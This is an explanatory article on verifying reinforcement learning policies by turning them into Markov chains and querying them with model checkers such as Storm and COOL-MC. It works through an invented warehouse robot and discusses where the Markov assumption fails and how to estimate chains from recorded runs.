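# Modelling reinforcement learning agents as discrete-time Markov chains, and the Markov assumption behind the results

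## What a Markov chain model of a trained agent is

A Markov chain is a mathematical model of something that moves from state to state in separate steps, with a fixed probability for each move. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. Engineers use Markov chains to study systems such as unreliable hardware and communication protocols. Researchers have also applied them to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After training, the agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule. This rule and the agent's environment together determine the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a Markov chain can describe this movement.

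Researchers model a trained agent as a Markov chain because a program called a *model checker* can answer questions about the chain exactly. Given the chain and a precisely stated question, such as how likely the agent is to crash before it finishes its task, the model checker computes the probability. PRISM and Storm are two well-known model checkers. In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker contrast model checking with simulation. Simulation gives approximate answers from a sample of executions, whereas a model checker covers every execution of the model. Whether the probability also holds for the agent depends on whether the agent and its environment behave like the chain, and it is easy to build a chain whose states leave out earlier events that affect what happens next.

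### From an environment and a policy to a chain

The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, including one start state, and a set of actions. For each state and each action available there, it gives the probability of every possible next state. For a mobile robot, a state might include its position, its speed and the positions of the obstacles around it. In reinforcement learning, an MDP also has rewards, which are numbers that score each move during training, but they aren't needed to answer a question about crashes.

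An MDP does not specify which action the agent takes. The agent chooses using a *policy*, a trained rule that maps what it observes to an action or to a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, classifies policies by whether they use randomness and whether they use memory. A *memoryless* policy depends only on the current state. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) both work with memoryless policies, and in the second a language model picks the actions. A policy need not receive the whole state. In *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on policies for keeping blood platelets in stock, an observation function converts the state into the policy's input.

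Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a *discrete-time Markov chain*, called the *induced chain*. A chain consists of a set of states (finite here), a starting state, and a matrix P whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1. States can also have *labels*, such as "crash", so that a user can ask about crashes without listing every state that counts as one. "Discrete-time" means that time is measured only in steps. For an agent, one step is normally one decision.

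A *run*, also called a trace, trajectory or path, is one sequence of states from start to end. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

### A robot with five states

In an invented example, a robot carries parts across a warehouse under a trained policy. It starts each mission in the state Clear, with no obstacle nearby. Near an obstacle, it is in one of two states. In Close-passing it is on its way past, and in Close-stuck it has wedged itself into a spot it cannot easily leave. A mission ends in Done or Crash. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state.

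| From | Clear | Close-passing | Close-stuck | Done | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Close-passing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Close-stuck | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Done | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers depend on both the policy and the warehouse. The 0.01 in the top row, for instance, depends on how often awkward corners turn up and how the policy steers when one does. A different policy in the same warehouse would have a different table. The run Clear, Clear, Close-stuck, Close-stuck, Crash has probability 0.85 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.0007.

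Researchers have modelled physical robots with about five states. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang described a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner by its level of risk, which they determined from the distance to the nearest obstacle. The five states were negligible risk (more than three metres), three intermediate levels, the mildest of which was two to three metres, and a crash. A separate two-state chain tracked whether the mission was still going on.

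### The Markov property

What makes the table a complete description is the *Markov property*: given the present state, the past does not change the probabilities of what comes next. Write Xₙ for the state after n steps. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* states the property as

P(Xₙ₊₁ = j | Xₙ = i, Xₙ₋₁ = iₙ₋₁, …, X₀ = i₀) = p(i, j)

for every possible history i₀, …, iₙ₋₁. The example there is a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.4. Someone who knows the gambler's present fortune learns nothing more about the next bet from hearing how the earlier ones went.

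This is obvious for the gambler, but it is a substantial claim about the robot. It means that a robot in Close-stuck has a 10% chance of crashing at the next step, no matter how long it has been stuck or how many times it has already freed itself on the same mission. The robot's past brought it to its present state, but that state must capture everything in the past that affects what happens next.

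The formula also assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step, since its right-hand side has no n in it. This assumption is called *time-homogeneity*; *An Introduction to Stochastic Modeling* (2011) uses the term "stationary transition probabilities". A process can have the Markov property without being time-homogeneous. If the robot's brakes wore down on a known schedule, the current state and the step number would still determine the probabilities of the next state, but a single table could not hold those probabilities because they would change over time.

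### Putting a question to the chain

Users of model checkers write their questions in a formal language, most often *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). Its central operator, P, compares the probability of some event with a bound. The most basic events are about *reachability*, whether a run ever gets to a given set of states, and for these the logic has the symbol F, read "eventually". Two examples for the robot:

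- `P≤0.05 [ F crash ]` means "the probability of ever reaching a crash state is at most 5%". It is true or false of the starting state.
- `P=? [ F≤10 crash ]` means "what is the probability of reaching a crash state within ten steps?" Its value is a number.

The second form is strictly an addition to PCTL, in which every formula is either true or false. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) calls it a PCTL query rather than a property, and notes that Storm can still compute it. People usually want the number, because "false" for the 5% bound does not distinguish a robot that crashes on 6% of its missions from one that crashes on 60%.

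A third symbol, U for "until", adds a condition that must hold until the chain reaches the target state. If both Close states carry the label "close", then `P=? [ ¬close U done ]` is the probability of finishing a mission without coming near an obstacle. For this robot, only the moves from Clear to itself and to Done are allowed, so the probability x satisfies x = 0.85x + 0.05, which gives x = 1/3.

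Reachability probabilities are a special case of an agent's *value function*, which gives, for each state, the total reward the agent can expect from there on. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) notes that the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal equals the optimal value function when entering the goal earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. Under the same conditions, a fixed policy's probability of reaching the goal equals that policy's own value function. But training algorithms commonly use discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the robot's crash probability, calculated below as 9.1%, would shrink to roughly 7%. A value learned with discounting is therefore not a crash probability, even when the only reward is a penalty for crashing.

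A model checker can also analyze the MDP itself, without fixing a policy. It then computes the lowest or highest probability that any policy could achieve. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* compares the policies under test with these optimal values. This is sensible because a 9% crash rate is close to optimal if the best possible policy crashes 8% of the time, but not if the best possible policy never crashes.

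### Solving for the crash probability by hand

To compute the probability of ever crashing, the model checker sets up one unknown for each state. Kwiatkowska and Parker describe the procedure in two stages.

The program first searches the graph, ignoring how likely each possible move is, to find the states from which reaching the target is certain and those from which it is impossible. In the robot's case, Crash gets the value 1 and Done gets the value 0. The basic reason for the search is that Done leads only to itself, so its equation would be x = x, which any number satisfies. The search also avoids rounding errors for these states.

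For every remaining state, the probability of reaching the target is the average of the probabilities at its successors, weighted by how likely each successor is. Write c, p and s for the probability of ever crashing from Clear, from Close-passing and from Close-stuck. The rows of the table give

c = 0.85c + 0.09p + 0.01s + 0.05 × 0

p = c

s = 0.8s + 0.1c + 0.1 × 1

The last equation simplifies to s = 0.5 + 0.5c. Put this and p = c into the first:

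c = 0.94c + 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5c) = 0.945c + 0.005

So 0.055c = 0.005, and c = 1/11. The robot crashes on about 9.1% of its missions. From Close-stuck, the probability of a crash is 6/11, or about 55%.

A robot leaving Close-stuck is equally likely to move to Crash or Clear, so half of all stuck episodes end in a crash. Close-passing always leads back to Clear, so it doesn't affect the odds of crashing. At each step in Clear, the robot has a 0.05 chance of finishing and a 0.005 chance of starting a stuck episode that ends in a crash, so on average it succeeds ten times for every crash.

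A model with more states has more equations, but they are still linear. Gaussian elimination can solve small systems. For large ones, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that tools generally use iterative methods such as Jacobi or Gauss-Seidel, which start from a guess and repeatedly improve it. A question with a step limit doesn't require solving equations, because the program can multiply by the transition matrix once for each step. For ten steps, the robot's crash probability is about 2.2%. This is far below 9.1% because an average mission lasts about 21 steps and many crashes happen after the tenth step.

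### The absorbing-chain formula

The robot's chain is an absorbing Markov chain, so the whole calculation can be written as one expression. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines a state as *absorbing* if the process can never leave it, and a chain as absorbing if it has at least one such state and can reach one from every state. The other states are *transient*. Here, Done and Crash are absorbing and the remaining three states are transient. Any agent whose episodes are certain to end eventually gives an absorbing chain.

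Let Q be the part of the transition matrix that holds the moves among the transient states, and let R hold the probabilities of going from each of them straight to the target. For the robot, with the states in the order Clear, Close-passing, Close-stuck and with Crash as the target:

```
      0.85   0.09   0.01             0
Q  =  1      0      0          R  =  0
      0.1    0      0.8              0.1
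```

The probabilities of eventually reaching the target are then

(I − Q)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse looks opaque until one writes it out as the sum I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …. The entry of Qⁿ in row i and column j is the probability that a process that started in i is in j after n steps, with the mission still going on. Summed over all n, this gives the expected number of steps that the process spends in j before it ends. Multiplying by R weights each of those steps by the chance that the next move hits the target.

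For a mission that starts in Clear, the top row of (I − Q)⁻¹ is 200/11, 18/11 and 10/11, so the robot spends on average about 18.2 steps in Clear, 1.6 in Close-passing and 0.9 in Close-stuck. The robot can move directly to Crash only from Close-stuck, with probability 0.1 per step. The probability of a crash is therefore 10/11 × 0.1 = 1/11, the same as before.

### What the chain adds to a check of single decisions

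Much of the work on verifying trained policies checks single decisions rather than whole missions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this dominant approach step-wise. It considers the neural network alone, without the environment, and a region of possible inputs, such as all the sensor readings that an obstacle straight ahead could produce under a limited amount of noise. A solver then tries to prove that no input in the region leads to an unsafe action such as driving forward. The survey rates these tools as the most mature in the field, but warns that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe as errors add up over a long run.

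In the robot example, no move from Clear or Close-passing leads directly to a crash. The worst result of a single decision in Clear is that the robot gets stuck, which happens 1% of the time. An inspector who reviewed the decisions one at a time might well accept each of them. But the robot makes about 18 decisions in Clear per mission, and half of the stuck episodes end badly, so one mission in eleven is lost. That figure depends on how long missions last and what happens after a bad move, neither of which is a property of any single decision.

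A policy can also fail even when every decision it makes is safe. Dong and colleagues give the example of a policy that steers its vehicle in circles forever, which is useless even though it hits nothing. In the chain of such a policy, `P=? [ F crash ]` is 0, but `P=? [ F done ]` is also 0, so checking the second property reveals the failure.

A step-wise proof has the advantage of covering every input in its region, including ones that hardly ever occur, whereas an agent with a small crash probability can still make a dreadful decision in some rare state. Reasoning about whole runs also takes a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main obstacle, and they find no standard benchmarks for methods of this type. Still, someone deciding whether to let the robot into the warehouse will want to know how often it crashes, and working that out requires a model that includes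 the missions.

### Where the Markov property can fail

The value 1/11 is correct for the table, but it applies to the robot only if the robot's movement through these five states has the Markov property with fixed probabilities. This condition can fail in four places.

The *environment model* may leave out something that lasts from one step to the next, such as an oil patch on the floor, so that an earlier skid makes another more likely. A *policy with memory*, such as a recurrent neural network, can act differently in the same state depending on its earlier inputs. The *grouping of states* can hide a difference that matters. For example, a recording that holds only the distance to the nearest obstacle merges Close-passing and Close-stuck into one state, and how long the robot has already been close then helps to predict whether it will crash. The probabilities themselves *change over time*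 if the brakes wear, the warehouse is rearranged or the policy is trained further, so a table that was once right may become wrong.

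## Building the chain exactly from a policy and an environment model

Anyone who has both the trained policy and an MDP of its environment can calculate the induced chain instead of estimating it. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a then leads to state s′. The chain's transition probabilities are

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s, a, s′)

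where the sum runs over the actions available in s. Each action contributes its own chance of leading to s′, weighted by how often the policy picks it. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in a given state, only one term is left.

The warehouse robot's policy is stochastic. In the Clear state, the robot drives straight on with probability 0.6 and takes a detour with probability 0.4. The last row of the table is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by these probabilities.

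| In Clear | Probability of choosing it | Next: Clear | Next: Close | Next: Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Detour | 0.4 | 0.955 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| Induced chain | | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Under either action, one close encounter in ten leaves the robot stuck. The 0.10 therefore splits into 0.09 for Close-passing and 0.01 for Close-stuck, as in the robot's original table.

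For a random policy, one has to average the rows over the actions before solving the equations. Doing so gives the mixed policy a crash probability of 9.1%. A robot that always took the likelier action, driving straight on, would at each step in Clear finish with probability 0.07 and get stuck with probability 0.015. Half of the stuck episodes end in a crash, so its crash probability would be 0.0075/0.0775, or 9.7%. A robot that always took the detour would crash on 5.9% of its missions. The 60:40 average of these two results, 8.2%, is too low because the policy chooses afresh at every step and driving straight on ends missions faster, so that action decides most of the outcomes.

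### Exploring only what the policy can reach

The program that builds the chain doesn't need a complete list of the MDP's states. Environment models usually come in the PRISM language, as a short set of commands. Each command gives the states in which an action is available and the probabilities of its results. If the robot's states have the numbers 0 to 4, in the order of the original table, the command for driving straight on in Clear is

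`[straight] s=0 -> 0.78:(s'=0) + 0.135:(s'=1) + 0.015:(s'=2) + 0.07:(s'=3);`

From such commands, a program can work out the successors of a state when it gets there. The best-known tool for doing this with neural-network policies is COOL-MC, which Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez presented in 2022 in the first of several papers titled *COOL-MC*. It connects the network to Storm and proceeds as follows:

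1. Put the initial state on a list of states to explore.
2. Take a state from the list, feed it to the network and read off the action, or the probability of each action.
3. For every action with a probability above zero, find the successors in the environment model and calculate P(s, s′) with the formula. Put any state that is new on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm.

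The program treats the network as a black box and never analyzes its weights, so the number of layers affects only how long each query takes.

The result describes the agent only if the program treats the network's output exactly as the deployed agent does. For example, a network can give its highest score to an action that is unavailable in the current state. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, COOL-MC then takes the first available action in alphabetical order. A robot that stood still instead would have a different chain. Language models raise a similar problem because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. The policies in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* therefore run with a fixed random seed to make the answers repeatable.

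The program can also stop exploring where the answer is already known, for instance after a crash. This saves work, but the resulting chain can be used only for that question. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* includes six networks that steer a taxi and complete two jobs with probability 1. When the author, Dennis Gross, checked the same networks on three jobs, two of the networks had a success probability of 0. Their faults were in states after the second job, which the first check had not explored.

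Storm can also compute an optimal policy itself, without a neural network, apply it to the MDP and then check further properties of the resulting chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives the example of a game in which the player has to pick fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the best chance of winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy chosen only to pick the cherries.

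### How much smaller the chain is

The full MDP contains every state that any sequence of actions could reach. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, so the agent never reaches whole regions of the MDP. For example, a taxi that refuels in time never enters the states where its tank is empty. In the 2022 *COOL-MC* paper, the taxi environment has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, but the chain built from a trained policy has 252 states and 507 transitions. For a simple stock-trading environment, the number of states falls from 14,760 to 130.

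The saving is much smaller when most of the movement is outside the agent's control. In the same paper's collision-avoidance task, one agent and two obstacles move on a 10 × 10 grid. The MDP has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The induced chain still has exactly 1,000,000 states, the number of ways to place an agent and two obstacles on 100 cells, but it has only 29 million transitions, few enough to fit in memory. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain has almost 3 million states and 89 million transitions, and the check failed.

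Time runs short as well as memory. For the 10 × 10 grid, building the chain took 3,106 seconds and checking it took 226.

### Policies that choose at random

COOL-MC originally handled stochastic policies by always taking the most likely action, the shortcut that gave 9.7% for the robot. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced this with the full formula. Their program builds a reduced MDP that keeps only the actions that have positive probability under the policy, then merges these actions into a chain.

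The experiments use three environments. In Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall and must dodge falling objects. In Avoidance, an agent must keep clear of two moving obstacles. The two baselines are the old shortcut and a check of the whole MDP without a policy. Each table cell gives the probability, the number of states and the total time.

| Question | Likeliest action only | Full random policy | Whole MDP |
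|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 0.7; 123 states; 2.5 s | 0.7; 496 states; 11 s | 1.0; 496 states; 0.06 s |
| Freeway: turn back to the start | 1.0; 21 states; 0.5 s | 1.0; 272 states; 6 s | 1.0; 272 states; 0.07 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0; 8,192 states; 146 s | 1.0; 40,960 states; 1,313 s | 1.0; 40,960 states; 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84; 625 states; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625 states; 1,325 s | 1.0; 15,625 states; 2 s |

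The Crazy Climber row is the best argument for the method. The shortcut gives a collision probability of 0, while the policy as trained is certain to collide. In a finite chain, if a collision remains possible from every state, it will happen eventually, however unlikely it is at any one step. A rare bad choice that the shortcut leaves out can therefore change the probability from 0 to 1. A probability of 1 without a step limit gives little information about how soon the agent will collide, so a question with a limit, such as the 100-step one about Avoidance, is more useful.

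The figures for the whole MDP are only bounds on how a particular policy performs. In Freeway, some policy always gets across, but the trained policy does so 70% of the time.

The full random policy reaches as many states as the MDP in every row, and its chain has only 28% to 42% fewer transitions. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* explains a similar result by noting that its policies give every action a probability above zero, so no state drops out. The large reduction in the taxi example is therefore a benefit of deterministic policies and shouldn't be expected with a random one. Building the chain can even take far longer than checking the MDP, as the 1,325 seconds for Avoidance show.

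### Two uses from 2025

The list of reachable states is useful by itself. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used such lists to study which neurons in a taxi policy's network tend to be active together. The chain for one job gave them 12 states, and the chain for two jobs gave 206. For two jobs, their analysis ranked the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs as the most important inputs. When they cut the connections from these inputs and checked the policy again, the probability of completing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, about what one would expect from a taxi that picks one of four destinations at random.

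*Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* deals with policies that run as circuits on a quantum computer. On real hardware, an engineer can learn the action probabilities of such a policy only by running the circuit many times. Gross instead calculated them from a mathematical model of the circuit and put them into the formula. In Freeway, the quantum policy crosses the road with probability 0.621, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary one. Both chains have 496 states, but the quantum one took 84 seconds and the ordinary one 4.

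He then added noise to the circuit and rebuilt the chain at each noise level. Two types of noise made the policies worse in every environment. But in a small skiing task, a low level of amplitude damping, in which the circuit loses energy, raised the quantum policy's result to 27% above that of the ordinary policy. This surprising gain can't be due to too few test runs, because the results were calculated from the chain without any test runs.

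### Why the chain has the Markov property

For a memoryless policy, the right-hand side of the formula contains nothing earlier than the present state, so the chain has the Markov property by construction and testing for it is unnecessary.

This remains true when the agent observes only part of the state. If it observes O(s) in state s, the formula uses π(a | O(s)) in place of π(a | s), and everything else stays the same. Suppose the robot's sensor gives the same reading in Close-passing and Close-stuck. The policy must then act the same way in both, which may make it worse. But the two remain separate states in the chain, each with its own successors, so the crash probability is correct for that policy.

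Researchers use this to test how much detail a policy needs. The 2022 *COOL-MC* paper describes a taxi policy that receives the fuel level 6 whenever the true level is anywhere from 6 to 10. Because the chain still tracks the true level, grouping the policy's inputs doesn't make the model less accurate, as grouping the chain's own states can.

### Policies with memory

Gross and Spieker name memory as a limit of their method. The remedy is to make the memory part of the state. Let m be the content of the agent's memory, let z = O(s) be its present observation, and let u(m′ | m, z) be the probability that the memory changes from m to m′. The chain then moves between pairs, with probabilities

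P((s, m), (s′, m′)) = u(m′ | m, z) Σₐ π(a | m, z) P(s, a, s′)

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use this product of environment and memory in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of the next pair of environment state and memory state depends only on the current pair, so the pairs have the Markov property even where the environment states alone do not. *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for agents whose memory update also uses the latest action and the next observation, every finite sequence of pairs has the same probability in the chain as under the original agent.

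In the extreme case, the memory holds everything that has happened so far. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) defines the induced chain this way, with whole histories as states. This works for any policy, but the chain has infinitely many states if runs can be arbitrarily long. In practice, it is difficult to find a memory with few enough values.

Stacked frames are an easy case. Many agents receive the last few observations together, so that their input shows, for example, which way an object is moving. If the agent receives k observations, its memory is the previous k − 1. At each step, the newest observation enters the memory and the oldest drops out.

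Suppose the robot's policy received both the present reading and the previous one, and always took the detour in Clear if the previous reading was "near". Clear would split into two states, one with the mixed row from the table above for a previous reading of "far", and one with the detour row for "near". Close-stuck would also split, since the robot may have just arrived there or have been there already. Close-passing would not, because the robot enters it only from Clear and leaves at the next step. Done and Crash would not split either, so the five states would become seven. In general, each extra frame can multiply the number of pairs by the number of possible observations, although the program builds only the pairs that occur.

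The chain is harder to build when the policy is a recurrent network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) describes such a policy by two functions, one that updates the network's hidden state and one that turns the hidden state into action probabilities. The product construction applies in principle, but the hidden state consists of real numbers and can take infinitely many values. Different histories may never lead to the same value, in which case the exploration of states never ends.

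Hudák and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the network with a small controller. They train a recurrent policy, record its choices, and fit the controller to imitate them using a few memory values. Storm then checks the product of this controller and the environment. In a pursuit task with 314,000 environment states, a controller with three memory values succeeds with probability 0.84, compared with about 0.85 for the network in simulation. In a drone task with 520,000 states, the figures are 0.58 and 0.61.

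The loss was larger in one task where a single controller had to cope with 7,056 variants of the environment, and the gap widened as the network improved. A version of the imitating network without the restriction on memory values matched the original, so the restriction caused the gap. Whatever the size of the gap, the verified probability applies only to the controller, so someone who checks the controller and then deploys the network has no guarantee about the network.

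### Whether the environment model matches the world

The 9.1% crash probability holds in the warehouse only if the MDP describes the warehouse correctly. If the detour actually led to an obstacle with probability 0.05 instead of the model's 0.025, the crash probability would be 9.9%, but Storm would still compute 9.1% from the old table. Similarly, the construction guarantees the Markov property for the model, but an unmodelled oil patch can still break it in the warehouse.

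Even in simulation, the model used for verification can differ from the environment used for training. COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one simulated environment and verify it on a separately written PRISM model, and the 2022 *COOL-MC* paper says that the tool assumes no formal relation between the two. If the PRISM model contains a mistake, the user verifies the policy in an environment where it was not trained and will not run.

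The models used in published applications vary widely in quality. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked treatment policies on an MDP that other researchers built from about 17,000 patient records. He contrasts his exact probabilities with earlier statistical estimates of policy performance, which vary with the sample of patients. But the MDP's transition probabilities are themselves estimated from patient records, so his results are also uncertain, and the model checker does not account for that uncertainty. Each state is a cluster of similar patients, and it is an open question whether a patient's cluster captures everything in the medical history that affects what happens next.

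The model in the bridge-maintenance paper, also titled *COOL-MC*, is further from reality. The trained policy violates the safety requirement with probability 3.5% over 20 years, although the best possible policy never does. Gross warns that he made up the deterioration rates, so the 3.5% is not a forecast for any real bridge. The model also assumes that inspectors' ratings show a bridge's true condition, while studies he cites found that inspectors' ratings of the same component differed by several points. The comparison between the two policies still holds within the model, where training missed a safer policy.

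For the quantum policies, the chain is exact only if the assumed noise matches the actual device's. Some noise doesn't fit the framework. Gross excludes thermal relaxation, for example, because it depends on time and the chain's probabilities must stay constant.

An interval model gives a range for each probability, so the result can reflect some of this uncertainty. The method still requires a written environment model. For many agents there is only a simulator or a physical machine, so the chain has to be built from recorded runs.

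## Estimating the chain from recorded runs

Turning recorded runs into a chain takes five steps:

1. Choose a small number of grouped states.
2. Replace every detailed state in the recordings with the group it belongs to.
3. For each pair of groups i and j, count the moves from i to j.
4. Divide each count by the total number of moves out of i.
5. Give the resulting table to a model checker.

The policy doesn't appear in these steps because the recordings already contain the results of its choices. The drawback is that a new policy requires new recordings, whereas someone with an MDP can put the new policy into the formula.

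### Choosing the grouped states

Counting transitions doesn't work on detailed states. Two laser scans are almost never identical, so nearly every state would occur once and have a single recorded successor. States can be grouped before counting, commonly in one of three ways.

States can be defined by risk level, as in the five distance bands that Dong and colleagues used for their wheeled robot. They can also be defined by predicates, which are true-or-false facts such as "an obstacle is within two metres" or "the battery is low". Each combination of true and false values is one state. *ProbGuard* (2025), which monitors language-model agents and intervenes before a violation, uses symbolic descriptions of the situation as states. A clustering algorithm can also group similar steps into states, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does with the steps of language-model agents. Clustering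 doesn't need an expert to define the states, but steps that look similar can still lead to different outcomes. State-merging algorithms instead group steps by comparing what follows them in the recordings.

The groups have to suit both the question and the amount of data. If one group contained both near misses and collisions, we could not use the chain to study collisions separately. A chain with m states has up to m(m − 1) probabilities to estimate, which is 20 for five states and 240 for the sixteen combinations of four predicates. Coarser groups leave fewer probabilities to estimate, but they are more likely to combine situations with different futures.

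The engineer must also decide what counts as a step. Some recorders write a line only when the group changes, so moves from a group to itself are missing. The omission doesn't affect the probability of ever crashing, but "within ten steps" then means within ten changes of group.

### Why dividing the counts works

The count ratios are the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the table of probabilities under which the recorded runs are most likely. For a run x₀, x₁, …, x_T with a known start, Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, writes the likelihood as the product of the one-step probabilities:

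p(x₀, x₁) × p(x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T₋₁, x_T)

The likelihood of several independent runs is the product of their likelihoods. If nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, the factor p(i, j) occurs nᵢⱼ times in total, so the logarithm of the likelihood is

Σᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ log p(i, j)

Each row of the table can be chosen separately, subject to the condition that it adds up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one successor to another must not bring any gain, so nᵢⱼ / p(i, j) must be the same for every successor j that occurred. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts:

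p̂(i, j) = nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of moves out of i. Leskelä and Dreveton (2025), in *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths*, credit this result to Anderson and Goodman, who published it in 1957.

The first line of the derivation uses p(i, j) as the factor for each step, which assumes both the Markov property and time-homogeneity. For an arbitrary process, the factor would be the probability of the next state given the whole run so far, and one couldn't add up all the moves from i to j regardless of what came before them. The rows of the resulting table always add up to 1, as a Markov chain's do, so one can't tell from the table alone whether the recorded process is a Markov chain.

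### Merging the robot's two Close states

If the warehouse robot's recorder stores only distances to obstacles, the two Close states merge into a single state, Close. As the number of complete missions grows, the row estimated from the counts for Close approaches an average of the two rows it replaces, weighted by how many steps the robot spends in each original state.

When the robot enters Close, it is passing with probability 0.9 and stuck with probability 0.1. A passing robot spends one step there. A stuck robot gets out or crashes with probability 0.2 at each step, so it stays for five steps on average. The expected number of steps per entry is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, of which the robot spends 0.9 passing and 0.5 stuck.

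| Next state | Moves while passing | Moves while stuck | Total per entry | Total divided by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19/28 |
| Close | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2/7 |
| Crash | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1/28 |

The last column is the Close row of the grouped chain. The Clear row is unchanged except that its two Close entries are added together.

| From | Clear | Close | Done | Crash |
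|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Close | 19/28 | 2/7 | 0 | 1/28 |
| Done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A log of eleven missions that matched the averages exactly would contain 200 moves out of Clear and 28 out of Close. Ten missions would end in Done and one in Crash.

If c and k are the probabilities of ever crashing from Clear and from Close, the Close row gives k = (19c + 1)/20 and the Clear row gives 0.15c = 0.1k. Together they give c = 1/11, as in the five-state chain. A chain counted from complete runs always gives a probability of ever crashing equal to the share of recorded runs that crashed, because the average number of visits to each state is the same in the chain as in the recordings. Since that probability can be found without the chain, people build the chain to answer other questions, such as how likely a crash is within ten steps. The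 merged state can make those answers wrong, because its 1/28 chance of a crash is too high for a passing robot and too low for a stuck one.

### Unfinished runs and missing exits

Recordings often stop before the mission ends, for instance because the simulator has a step limit. Discarding these runs biases the estimate towards outcomes that happen quickly. If the warehouse recorder stopped after ten steps, about 39% of missions would be over, and 5.6% of those would have ended in a crash. A chain estimated from the finished missions alone would give that figure as the crash probability, instead of 9.1%.

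The better rule, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also follows, is to count the moves before the cut and add nothing for the cut itself. If the states have the Markov property, the likelihood of a shortened run is a product of fewer probabilities, and the estimates remain sound. Enough ten-step recordings would lead to 9.1% with the robot's five original states, but only 6.3% with the merged Close state. The ten-step limit cuts long stuck episodes short, so stuck robots account for 26% of the recorded steps in Close, compared with 36% over complete missions.

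The rule also requires that the reason for stopping be unrelated to what would have happened next. If a supervisor presses the emergency stop whenever the robot heads for a shelf, the recordings leave out the moves that would have led to crashes. "Stopped by supervisor" should then be a separate final state.

The last state of a run may also have no recorded exit, which leaves its row empty. Fischer avoids this by requiring the last state to have occurred earlier in the run, while Leskelä and Dreveton give an empty row equal probabilities for all states. The robot's recordings stop at Done, so with equal probabilities, a robot that had finished its mission would move to Crash with probability 1/4. The model checker would then compute that every mission eventually crashes. So the engineer has to specify that Done and Crash lead only to themselves.

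Finally, the runs may come from different conditions. Suppose the robot moves from Clear to Close with probability 0.06 at night and 0.14 during the day. If three quarters of the recorded Clear steps are from the night, the combined estimate is 0.08, which is too low if the robot will work mostly during the day. Leskelä and Dreveton prove an error bound for such mixed data. One part of the bound shrinks as the data grow, but the part that comes from differences between the sources does not. They also simulated a total of 10,000 steps, divided among chains that each deviated randomly from a target. The error fell as they spread the steps over more chains, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Their theorems cover chains that keep returning to every state, so the bounds don't apply directly to missions that end. Even so, the recordings should cover the conditions in which the robot will work,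 in about the same proportions.

### Dong and colleagues' wheeled robot

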